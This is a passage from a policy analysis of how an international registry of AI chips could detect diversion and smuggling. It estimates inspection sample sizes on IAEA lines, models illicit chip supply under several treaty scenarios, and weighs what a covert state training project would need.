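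### How large a loss, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors plan for both the size of a diversion and its timing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets the significant quantity, roughly the material for one bomb, at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much between two stocktakings. In an example from the 1982 manual, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers of low-enriched uranium, each with 20 kilograms, and the goal is to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so the formula calls for inspectors to check 470 containers.

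The timeliness goal depends on how long a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These times assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these figures, although the IAEA may allow more time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

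No treaty has set a significant quantity for chips. It would have to be based on how much computing a forbidden project needs. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At the speed the drafters assume, 32 H100s would take a year to complete a run of that size. The table shows how the threshold affects the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection among 20 million H100s.

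| Smallest forbidden run, in operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 19,000 |
| 10^25 | 320 | 186,000 |
| 10^24 | 32 | 1.8 million |

Using more chips for a shorter time would not make a cheat harder to catch if inspectors also checked more often. Finishing a run of 10^25 operations in three months takes 1,280 H100s. Inspectors would then need a full round of checks every quarter, but each round could be smaller because more chips would be missing. They would still make about 187,000 checks a year.

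Random visits are not enough at a threshold of 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have to make nearly two million checks a year, and a cheat with 1,000 missing chips could finish the run in 12 days. The draft treaty's cameras and permanent inspectors make more sense here. If a project only runs existing models, its chips are useful from the day they are switched on, so there is no training run for inspectors to stop before it finishes.

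These thresholds would also have to fall over time. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that inspectors need more samples as chips get faster and as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability. If that computing halved every year, a threshold of 1,000 chips would have to drop to 125 after three years. The number of checks would rise from 60,000 to about 474,000, even if the number of chips in the world stayed the same.

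If chips stay missing, inspectors can detect the loss sooner, at little cost, by spreading out their checks. Instead of checking 60,000 chips in one yearly round, they could check 15,000 every quarter. They would have a 53% chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 chips in the first round and a 95% chance by the fourth. The extra travel is probably worth it, since a cheat who removes chips just after a yearly round faces no risk of detection for almost twelve months.

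### Shavit's and Baker's proposals

Shavit proposes sampling chips to detect forbidden training runs, which a simple stock check would miss if the chips never left their declared address. The chips would save occasional snapshots of the AI model they were training, and inspectors would read the snapshots on a random sample of chips. He bases his estimate of how many inspectors are needed on a run of 10^25 operations, allowing for several more years of growth in chip production.

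The chips would have to save snapshots at random times, since an operator who knew the schedule could load a fake model just before each one. Saving snapshots can delay training, so Shavit wants the fewest that would still leave evidence on each chip. For example, if a chip saved an average of one snapshot a day, the chance that it saved none during a five-day run would be e^−5, or about 0.7%.

Baker plans for a much larger world stock of 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately high figure. He calculates that for a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if a violation needs 10,000 chips for a year, or 58,000 if it needs 100,000. With a world stock of 20 million chips, the same method gives only about 4,600 checks for a violation that needs 10,000. The choice of threshold accounts for most of the difference between these figures and 60,000.

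In his scheme, inspectors would make these checks at random times and on short notice. He also expects sampling to remain affordable as production grows, because an economy that made that many chips would be much larger.

### Substitutes, moved chips and chips in transit

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip when they ask for it, but an operator could present a substitute. Lee and colleagues describe how the IAEA plans for "gross", "partial" and "bias" defects, which range from a lot of material missing from a few items to a little missing from each of many. In the fuel-plant example, a quick test spots any container that has lost more than a fifth of its contents. A thief who took just under a fifth from each would have to tamper with about 375 containers instead of 75, so inspectors could catch that thief by thoroughly testing only 96 containers.

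Dummy chips make detection harder because each one that passes the quick test frees a whole accelerator, so the cheat needs only one dummy per chip taken. To detect 1,000 dummies among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to make all 299 checks with a test that dummies cannot pass. If a cheaper test exposed only one in five of the dummies checked, they would need about 1,500 checks, which would still save money if each check cost less than a fifth as much.

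That calculation works only if some dummies fail the cheap test. If they are all alike and all pass, checking more of them doesn't help.

Checking chip identities stops an operator from passing off chips borrowed from another declared site, but an operator who knew the sample in advance could still cheat. Only about three of 299 randomly chosen chips would be among the 1,000 missing ones. With a day's notice, the operator could return those three from the secret site to their racks and pass the inspection.

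Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive, and give the operator less time to present each chip than it would take to bring one from elsewhere. Baker also proposes that they watch the exits and examine anything that leaves a room they have not yet inspected. Otherwise, staff could move unregistered chips from one hall to the next as the inspectors advanced.

A registry entry could also falsely list a missing chip as in transit to another site. If each of 20 million chips moves once every four years and spends two weeks in transit, about 190,000 are in transit at any time, more than enough to conceal a loss of 1,000. Baker's minimum holding period would limit how often a site could use this excuse, and he proposes cameras throughout the journey and tracking devices on vehicles.

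Inspectors should also sample shipments on the road and on arrival. They should not announce which chips they plan to check, because the operator could again make sure that only those chips arrived.

### How a 0.1% error rate hides a loss

This section has so far treated every mismatch as cheating, but technicians will sometimes mistype a number or forget to record that they moved a chip during a repair. Nobody knows how often this would happen. Suppose that at a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the entries, or 100, are wrong for honest reasons, and that the operator has secretly removed 100 other chips.

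Inspectors make 2,950 checks, enough for a 95% chance of noticing 100 missing chips if the records are otherwise perfect. They would expect to find about six mismatches at this site, compared with about three at an honest site with the same error rate. If they treat any mismatch as a violation, they will almost certainly accuse the cheat, but also 95% of honest operators.

Inspectors could instead raise the alarm only when they find seven or more mismatches. About 3% of honest sites would then trigger a false alarm, but the chance of catching the cheat would fall from 95% to 38%, so the honest errors would probably hide the loss. To keep both false alarms and missed diversions at around 5%, inspectors would need roughly 14,000 checks, nearly five times as many. They would also need to know the honest error rate. If it could just as easily be 0.2%, an honest site might have 200 wrong entries,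 as many as the cheating site.

The problem is worse for the world register. At an error rate of 0.1%, 20,000 of its 20 million entries would be wrong. A sample of 60,000 would turn up about 60 mismatches from these errors, and the theft of 1,000 chips would add three. Chance commonly changes the total by about eight either way, so inspectors would not notice the extra three.

Inspectors therefore have to investigate mismatches instead of just counting them. If a technician put a chip in the wrong rack, somebody can find it and the inspector can test it, but an operator who has sent the chip to a secret site can't produce it. The inspectors would have to set a short deadline and watch the doors so that the operator can't bring the chip back. They should also count how often an operator fails to produce a chip, because three chips that nobody can find are more suspicious than many typing errors,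 which only show carelessness if no hardware is missing.

The 1982 IAEA manual discusses three possible responses to finding even one defect. Inspectors could check every item in the group, though the manual says this is generally not possible. They could let the plant correct its records and inspect again soon afterwards. Or they could estimate how much material the defects could account for, which the manual considers the most likely response. For chips, a second inspection seems best, provided it uses a new random sample, because it would give honest operators a reason to correct their records and make later mismatches easier to interpret.

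False alarms also do political damage. If inspectors visited 1,000 sites a year and wrongly accused 3% of them, they would make 30 false accusations annually, and governments would soon ignore the inspectors' accusations. A treaty body could reserve the word "violation" for cases where the operator still had not explained a missing chip after a second visit.

### Chips that no sample can include

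A sample drawn from the register can't include a chip that was never registered, however large the sample. Inspectors can partly get around this at declared sites by sampling the installed chips rather than the register. Baker would have them count the chips in server rooms, read the identities of some of them, and look for hidden rooms, as he proposes for chip factories. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a hall are unregistered, checking 299 chips picked at random from the racks gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one unregistered chip.

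Sampling doesn't work for a building that inspectors don't know about. Curtis and Wyckoff, summarising Shavit's proposal, note that it may not cover chips and data centres that were on the market before the rules began. To find hidden data centres, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests monitoring energy use, customs records and large payments, and rewarding whistleblowers. It also lists ways to evade these methods, such as putting the data centre inside a power plant, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or buying through shell companies.

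Inspectors can't calculate the odds for any of these methods because N is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e to China. Inspectors could check every registered chip in the world without learning how many of those were still hidden.

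## A combined model: how much illicit supply a registry would leave

The undeclared stock is a one-time amount, but the other leaks supply new chips every year:

yearly illicit supply = diversion from declared stock + undeclared production + leakage through holdouts + accelerators built from diverted components

Leaving the old stock out of the sum makes a registry easier to compare with today's export controls. The best available figure for today's flow is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 480,000 H100e, with an interval of 189,000 to 1,289,000.

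### Three scenarios

In the strong-inspection case, nearly every state joins, foundries register large dies, and inspectors test both chips and scrap. In the paper-declarations case, the same states file reports that nobody checks. In the large-holdout case, inspection is strong, but one big chip buyer stays outside the treaty.

| Input | Strong inspection | Paper declarations | Large holdout | Basis |
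|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, H100e a year | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million | Assumption |
| Declared stock, H100e | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million | Epoch AI, rounded |
| Declared stock diverted each year | 0.02% | 2.4% | 0.02% | Assumption |
| Output never declared | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | Assumption |
| Output sold to holdouts | 0.05% | 0.05% | 3% | Assumption |
| Holdout purchases re-exported | 50% | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
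| Accelerators rebuilt from parts, H100e a year | 6,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | Assumption |

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the results are only illustrative. The 0.02% diversion rate amounts to 4,000 H100e a year, four times the loss that 60,000 random checks would probably detect, which leaves some room for honest errors and slow investigations. The 2.4% rate for paper declarations equals today's entire illicit flow, because the front-company sales in the criminal cases would have passed a register without inspections. The 60,000 rebuilt accelerators are the earlier guess for unsupervised scrap, and strong inspection cuts that number by 90%.

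| H100e a year | Strong inspection | Paper declarations | Large holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion from declared stock | 4,000 | 480,000 | 4,000 |
| Undeclared production | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Leakage through holdouts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Accelerators from components | 6,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 35,000 | 645,000 | 330,000 |
| Change from today's 480,000 | −93% | +34% | −31% |

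With strong inspection, the registry reduces illicit supply compared with today's controls by 81% if today's flow is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and by 97% if it is at the top. The large-holdout result is less certain, because 330,000 is well above the bottom of the interval.

The comparison makes the registry look somewhat worse than it should, because the registry totals include every route while Epoch AI counts only finished chips smuggled into China. Its figure leaves out both chips that went to other countries and accelerators that Huawei built from Sophgo's dies.

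The strong scenario also depends heavily on registration at the foundry. Sophgo's dies were enough for roughly 260,000 to 370,000 H100e a year. If the registry did not cover chips until they were finished accelerators, and another front company placed a similar order, most of the 93% reduction would disappear.

### How much would have to leak

A registry would not reduce illicit supply if its leaks added up to today's illicit flow. The table shows how large undeclared production or holdout sales would each have to be to reach that point alone, with the other terms kept at their strong-inspection values.

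| Today's flow, H100e | Share of world output that goes undeclared | Share of world output sold to holdouts, if they re-export half |
|---|---|---|
| 189,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 480,000 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,289,000 | 6.4% | 12.6% |

If holdouts re-exported 90% of their purchases instead of half, the 4.5% would fall to 2.5%. The percentages also depend on world output, for which there is no good published figure. If chipmakers produced 40 million H100e a year, the break-even shares would be about half as large.

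Undeclared production is unlikely to reach 2.3% soon. To hide that much by underreporting yields, chipmakers everywhere would have to understate a 75% yield by about 1.7 percentage points, and TSMC's customers and memory suppliers hold records that could expose the false figures. Even if China hid every chip in Huawei's 2026 target for its main AI chip, about 380,000 H100e, the total would fall short of the 465,000 needed.

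Holdout sales could reach 4.5% much more easily, because nobody would have to conceal anything. Members would only have to keep selling to a large country that had refused to join. The break-even share excludes the chips that the holdout keeps, which its government could use without any inspector seeing them.

To match today's flow, diversion would have to remove about 2.2% of the declared stock each year. Inspectors who checked about 130 chips chosen at random from the global register would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss that large. Even a very small inspectorate would therefore notice diversion on today's scale if it could enter the sites and test the chips. Paper declarations do so badly because they don't include these physical checks.

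### If members can buy chips openly

The scenarios so far assume that buyers want unrecorded chips as much as they do now, but most of today's buyers probably want computing power, not secrecy. According to CNAS (2025), American chips are worth smuggling because they perform better, are more plentiful and have more mature software than the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy legally. If a treaty let those laboratories order the same chips from Nvidia, they would have little reason to pay a smuggler.

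Some evidence for this comes from July 2025, when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20. Demand for grey-market chips then seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. But China later restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the grey market recovered, so the episode was too short to prove much.

Smuggling continued during 2026, but the H200 is a poor test of legal access because Chinese companies had little chance to buy it legally. Early in the year, Washington approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to The Insider's *WP*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that the H200s had still not shipped in April because the two governments disagreed about the conditions. In November, The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop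 AI* (2026) still described American approval as difficult and Beijing as reportedly reluctant to buy.

Hidden dies, re-exports and rebuilt chips make money only if someone buys them, so lower demand should reduce every term in the equation. The table multiplies each total by the share of today's demand that remains.

| Demand remaining | Strong inspection | Paper declarations | Large holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
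| 100% | 35,000 | 645,000 | 330,000 |
| 25% | 8,750 | 161,000 | 82,500 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 64,500 | 33,000 |

Even paper declarations would do better than today's controls if demand fell by more than about a quarter, which seems likely if members can actually buy the chips they want. A registry could reduce smuggling substantially by making it unnecessary, but it would do so by letting China buy the chips that American controls are meant to deny it.

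Some commercial demand would remain. A Shenzhen vendor told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had bought Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. If members kept separate sanctions on those countries, those customers would still need him, whatever the registry allowed.

Chinese companies might also want to hide purchases from their own government. Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that Beijing has urged them to avoid the H20 and use domestic chips. A company that preferred Nvidia's chips might not want Chinese officials to see them in a national register. The Standard's sources say many technology companies already keep Nvidia hardware off their books because they fear American sanctions. An amnesty would therefore have to cover those sanctions too.

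A smaller market would make the remaining smugglers easier to notice. An order for 10,000 H100e is about 2% of today's estimated flow, but it would be 16% of the market with paper declarations and a tenth of today's demand. Fewer brokers and freight forwarders could make a living from the trade, and investigators would have fewer cases to sort through.

### What a secret buyer would pay

Buyers who cannot appear in the register would pay much more, which would work against this effect. Late in 2025, a server with eight B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China ($589,000 by Thubron's conversion), only 18% more than the American price of about $500,000. By April 2026, the Chinese price had reached about $1 million. The Standard's sources attribute the rise partly to the Supermicro prosecution, which had reduced supply, and partly to strong demand for computing.

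By November, vendors in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. These are asking prices, and vendors show the hardware only after payment, so the quotes do not establish how many servers anyone bought. The same trader warned that demand is very low above a certain price.

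The price increase suggests that the 2025 estimate may overstate today's flow. If tighter enforcement has cut smuggling to 189,000 H100e, the break-even values in the first row of the earlier table apply, and a large holdout could easily make a registry worse than the controls. But demand has also grown, so prices alone can't show how far the flow has fallen. The Standard reports that three Chinese AI developers saw use of their models rise as much as six- or sevenfold in a few months.

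High prices also tempt existing owners to sell their chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s came up for sale after the November rule on remote access. Two people told CNBC that the chips were meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An owner of 1,000 such chips could sell them for about $69 million at the American price, or about $400 million in Shenzhen if buyers there paid the quoted price. Under a registry, a price about six times the American one would also give a corrupt operator or official more reason to falsify an entry.

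Smugglers' offers were attractive even before these increases. Fortune (2026) describes an alleged message from March 2024 in which an American marketing executive promised millions of dollars in profit per order to potential partners, including people who could find Chinese customers to act as a fake front company. A treaty would leave fewer customers, but each might pay enough to interest an insider at a data centre or packaging plant.

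A government could afford the current premium, and rising prices would stop most companies long before they stopped a determined state. If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, a secret project would need 500 eight-chip servers to reach 10,000 H100e. Those servers would cost about $1.6 billion at the November price, compared with $275 million in the United States. Even at twice the November price, several governments could pay the $3.2 billion for a project they considered essential.

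Illicit supply would also depend on the price of legal chips. The United States takes a 25% cut of H200 sales to China. A similar levy on every legal chip, if passed on to buyers, would have added more to the price than the 18% markup on smuggled B300 servers in late 2025. Some ordinary companies would then have had a reason to keep smuggling, just as importers smuggled CFCs when an American tax made legal ones expensive. To deter them, inspections would need to make smuggling risky enough that the savings weren't worth it.

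### What a covert project needs

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. A 93% reduction still leaves 35,000 H100e a year. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above very different sizes. The table shows how quickly 35,000 or 3,500 H100e could reach each limit at the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

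| Largest permitted run, in operations | Proposal | Time with 35,000 H100e | Time with 3,500 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 8 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 11 months | 9 years |

If a single project obtained everything that leaked in one year under strong inspection, it could break any of these limits within the following year. If demand were a tenth of today's, only the two looser limits would hold for several years.

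This is a worst case, because different smugglers would sell to different buyers and the chips would arrive gradually. The times are also calculated as if the chips worked as efficiently as one cluster. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips each and train across them, and they consider it feasible for a state to secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts of power for such a run. Seven such clusters would hold 35,000 H100s.

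The percentage reduction is therefore a good measure of how well a registry controls a commercial market, but a poor measure of whether it stops a covert project. A total leak of 35,000 H100e rather than 480,000 makes little difference to a project that needs 320 for a year. Its buyers need to find one dishonest seller, which is harder in a smaller market but still possible.

### The input that matters most

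The amount of secret computing available in a treaty's first years depends most on the stock of undeclared chips left from before it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China, which is consistent with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025. If holders declared half of that 660,000, the remaining 330,000 would equal more than nine years of leaks under strong inspection.

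Ageing would reduce the undeclared stock only slowly. At the failure and repair rates used earlier for smuggled chips, between 226,000 and 292,000 of those 330,000 H100e would remain after four years. Over the same period, the four yearly leaks under strong inspection would add only 140,000 H100e in total.

Newer chips would make this old stock less competitive, but it could still sell. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, selling for up to $82,000. A registry that cut off new secret supply without allowing open purchases could also make hoarded chips more valuable, giving their owners another reason not to declare them. That risk is a strong argument for combining legal sales with an amnesty.

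Every 5% of the 660,000 H100e of old chips that stays hidden adds 33,000 H100e to the illicit supply, almost as much as all the other leaks add in a year under strong inspection. Of the yearly inputs, the share of output that members sell to holdouts matters most. Each additional 1% of world output sold to holdouts adds 100,000 H100e to the yearly leak if half is re-exported, nearly three times the total under strong inspection. Members can decide how much they sell to holdouts, but they can only estimate how many old chips are hidden.

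### Why today's smuggling cannot predict a state's supply

Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 H100e counts chips that many buyers obtained in a market where vendors advertised, competed and sought repeat customers. A state that wanted secret computing could instead leave some of its companies' old chips undeclared, protect a false certificate of destruction from scrutiny, or order a domestic factory to understate its output. None of these requires a broker, and chip prices in Shenzhen would have little influence on the state's decision.

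A state would also want one large supply for a particular purpose, so an average across all buyers is a poor guide to its chances of getting one. The state might get nothing if inspectors found its only source, or it might obtain 10,000 H100e in a year when the rest of the black market sold almost nothing. For the same reason, a 90% fall in commercial demand would not make a secret state project 90% less likely.
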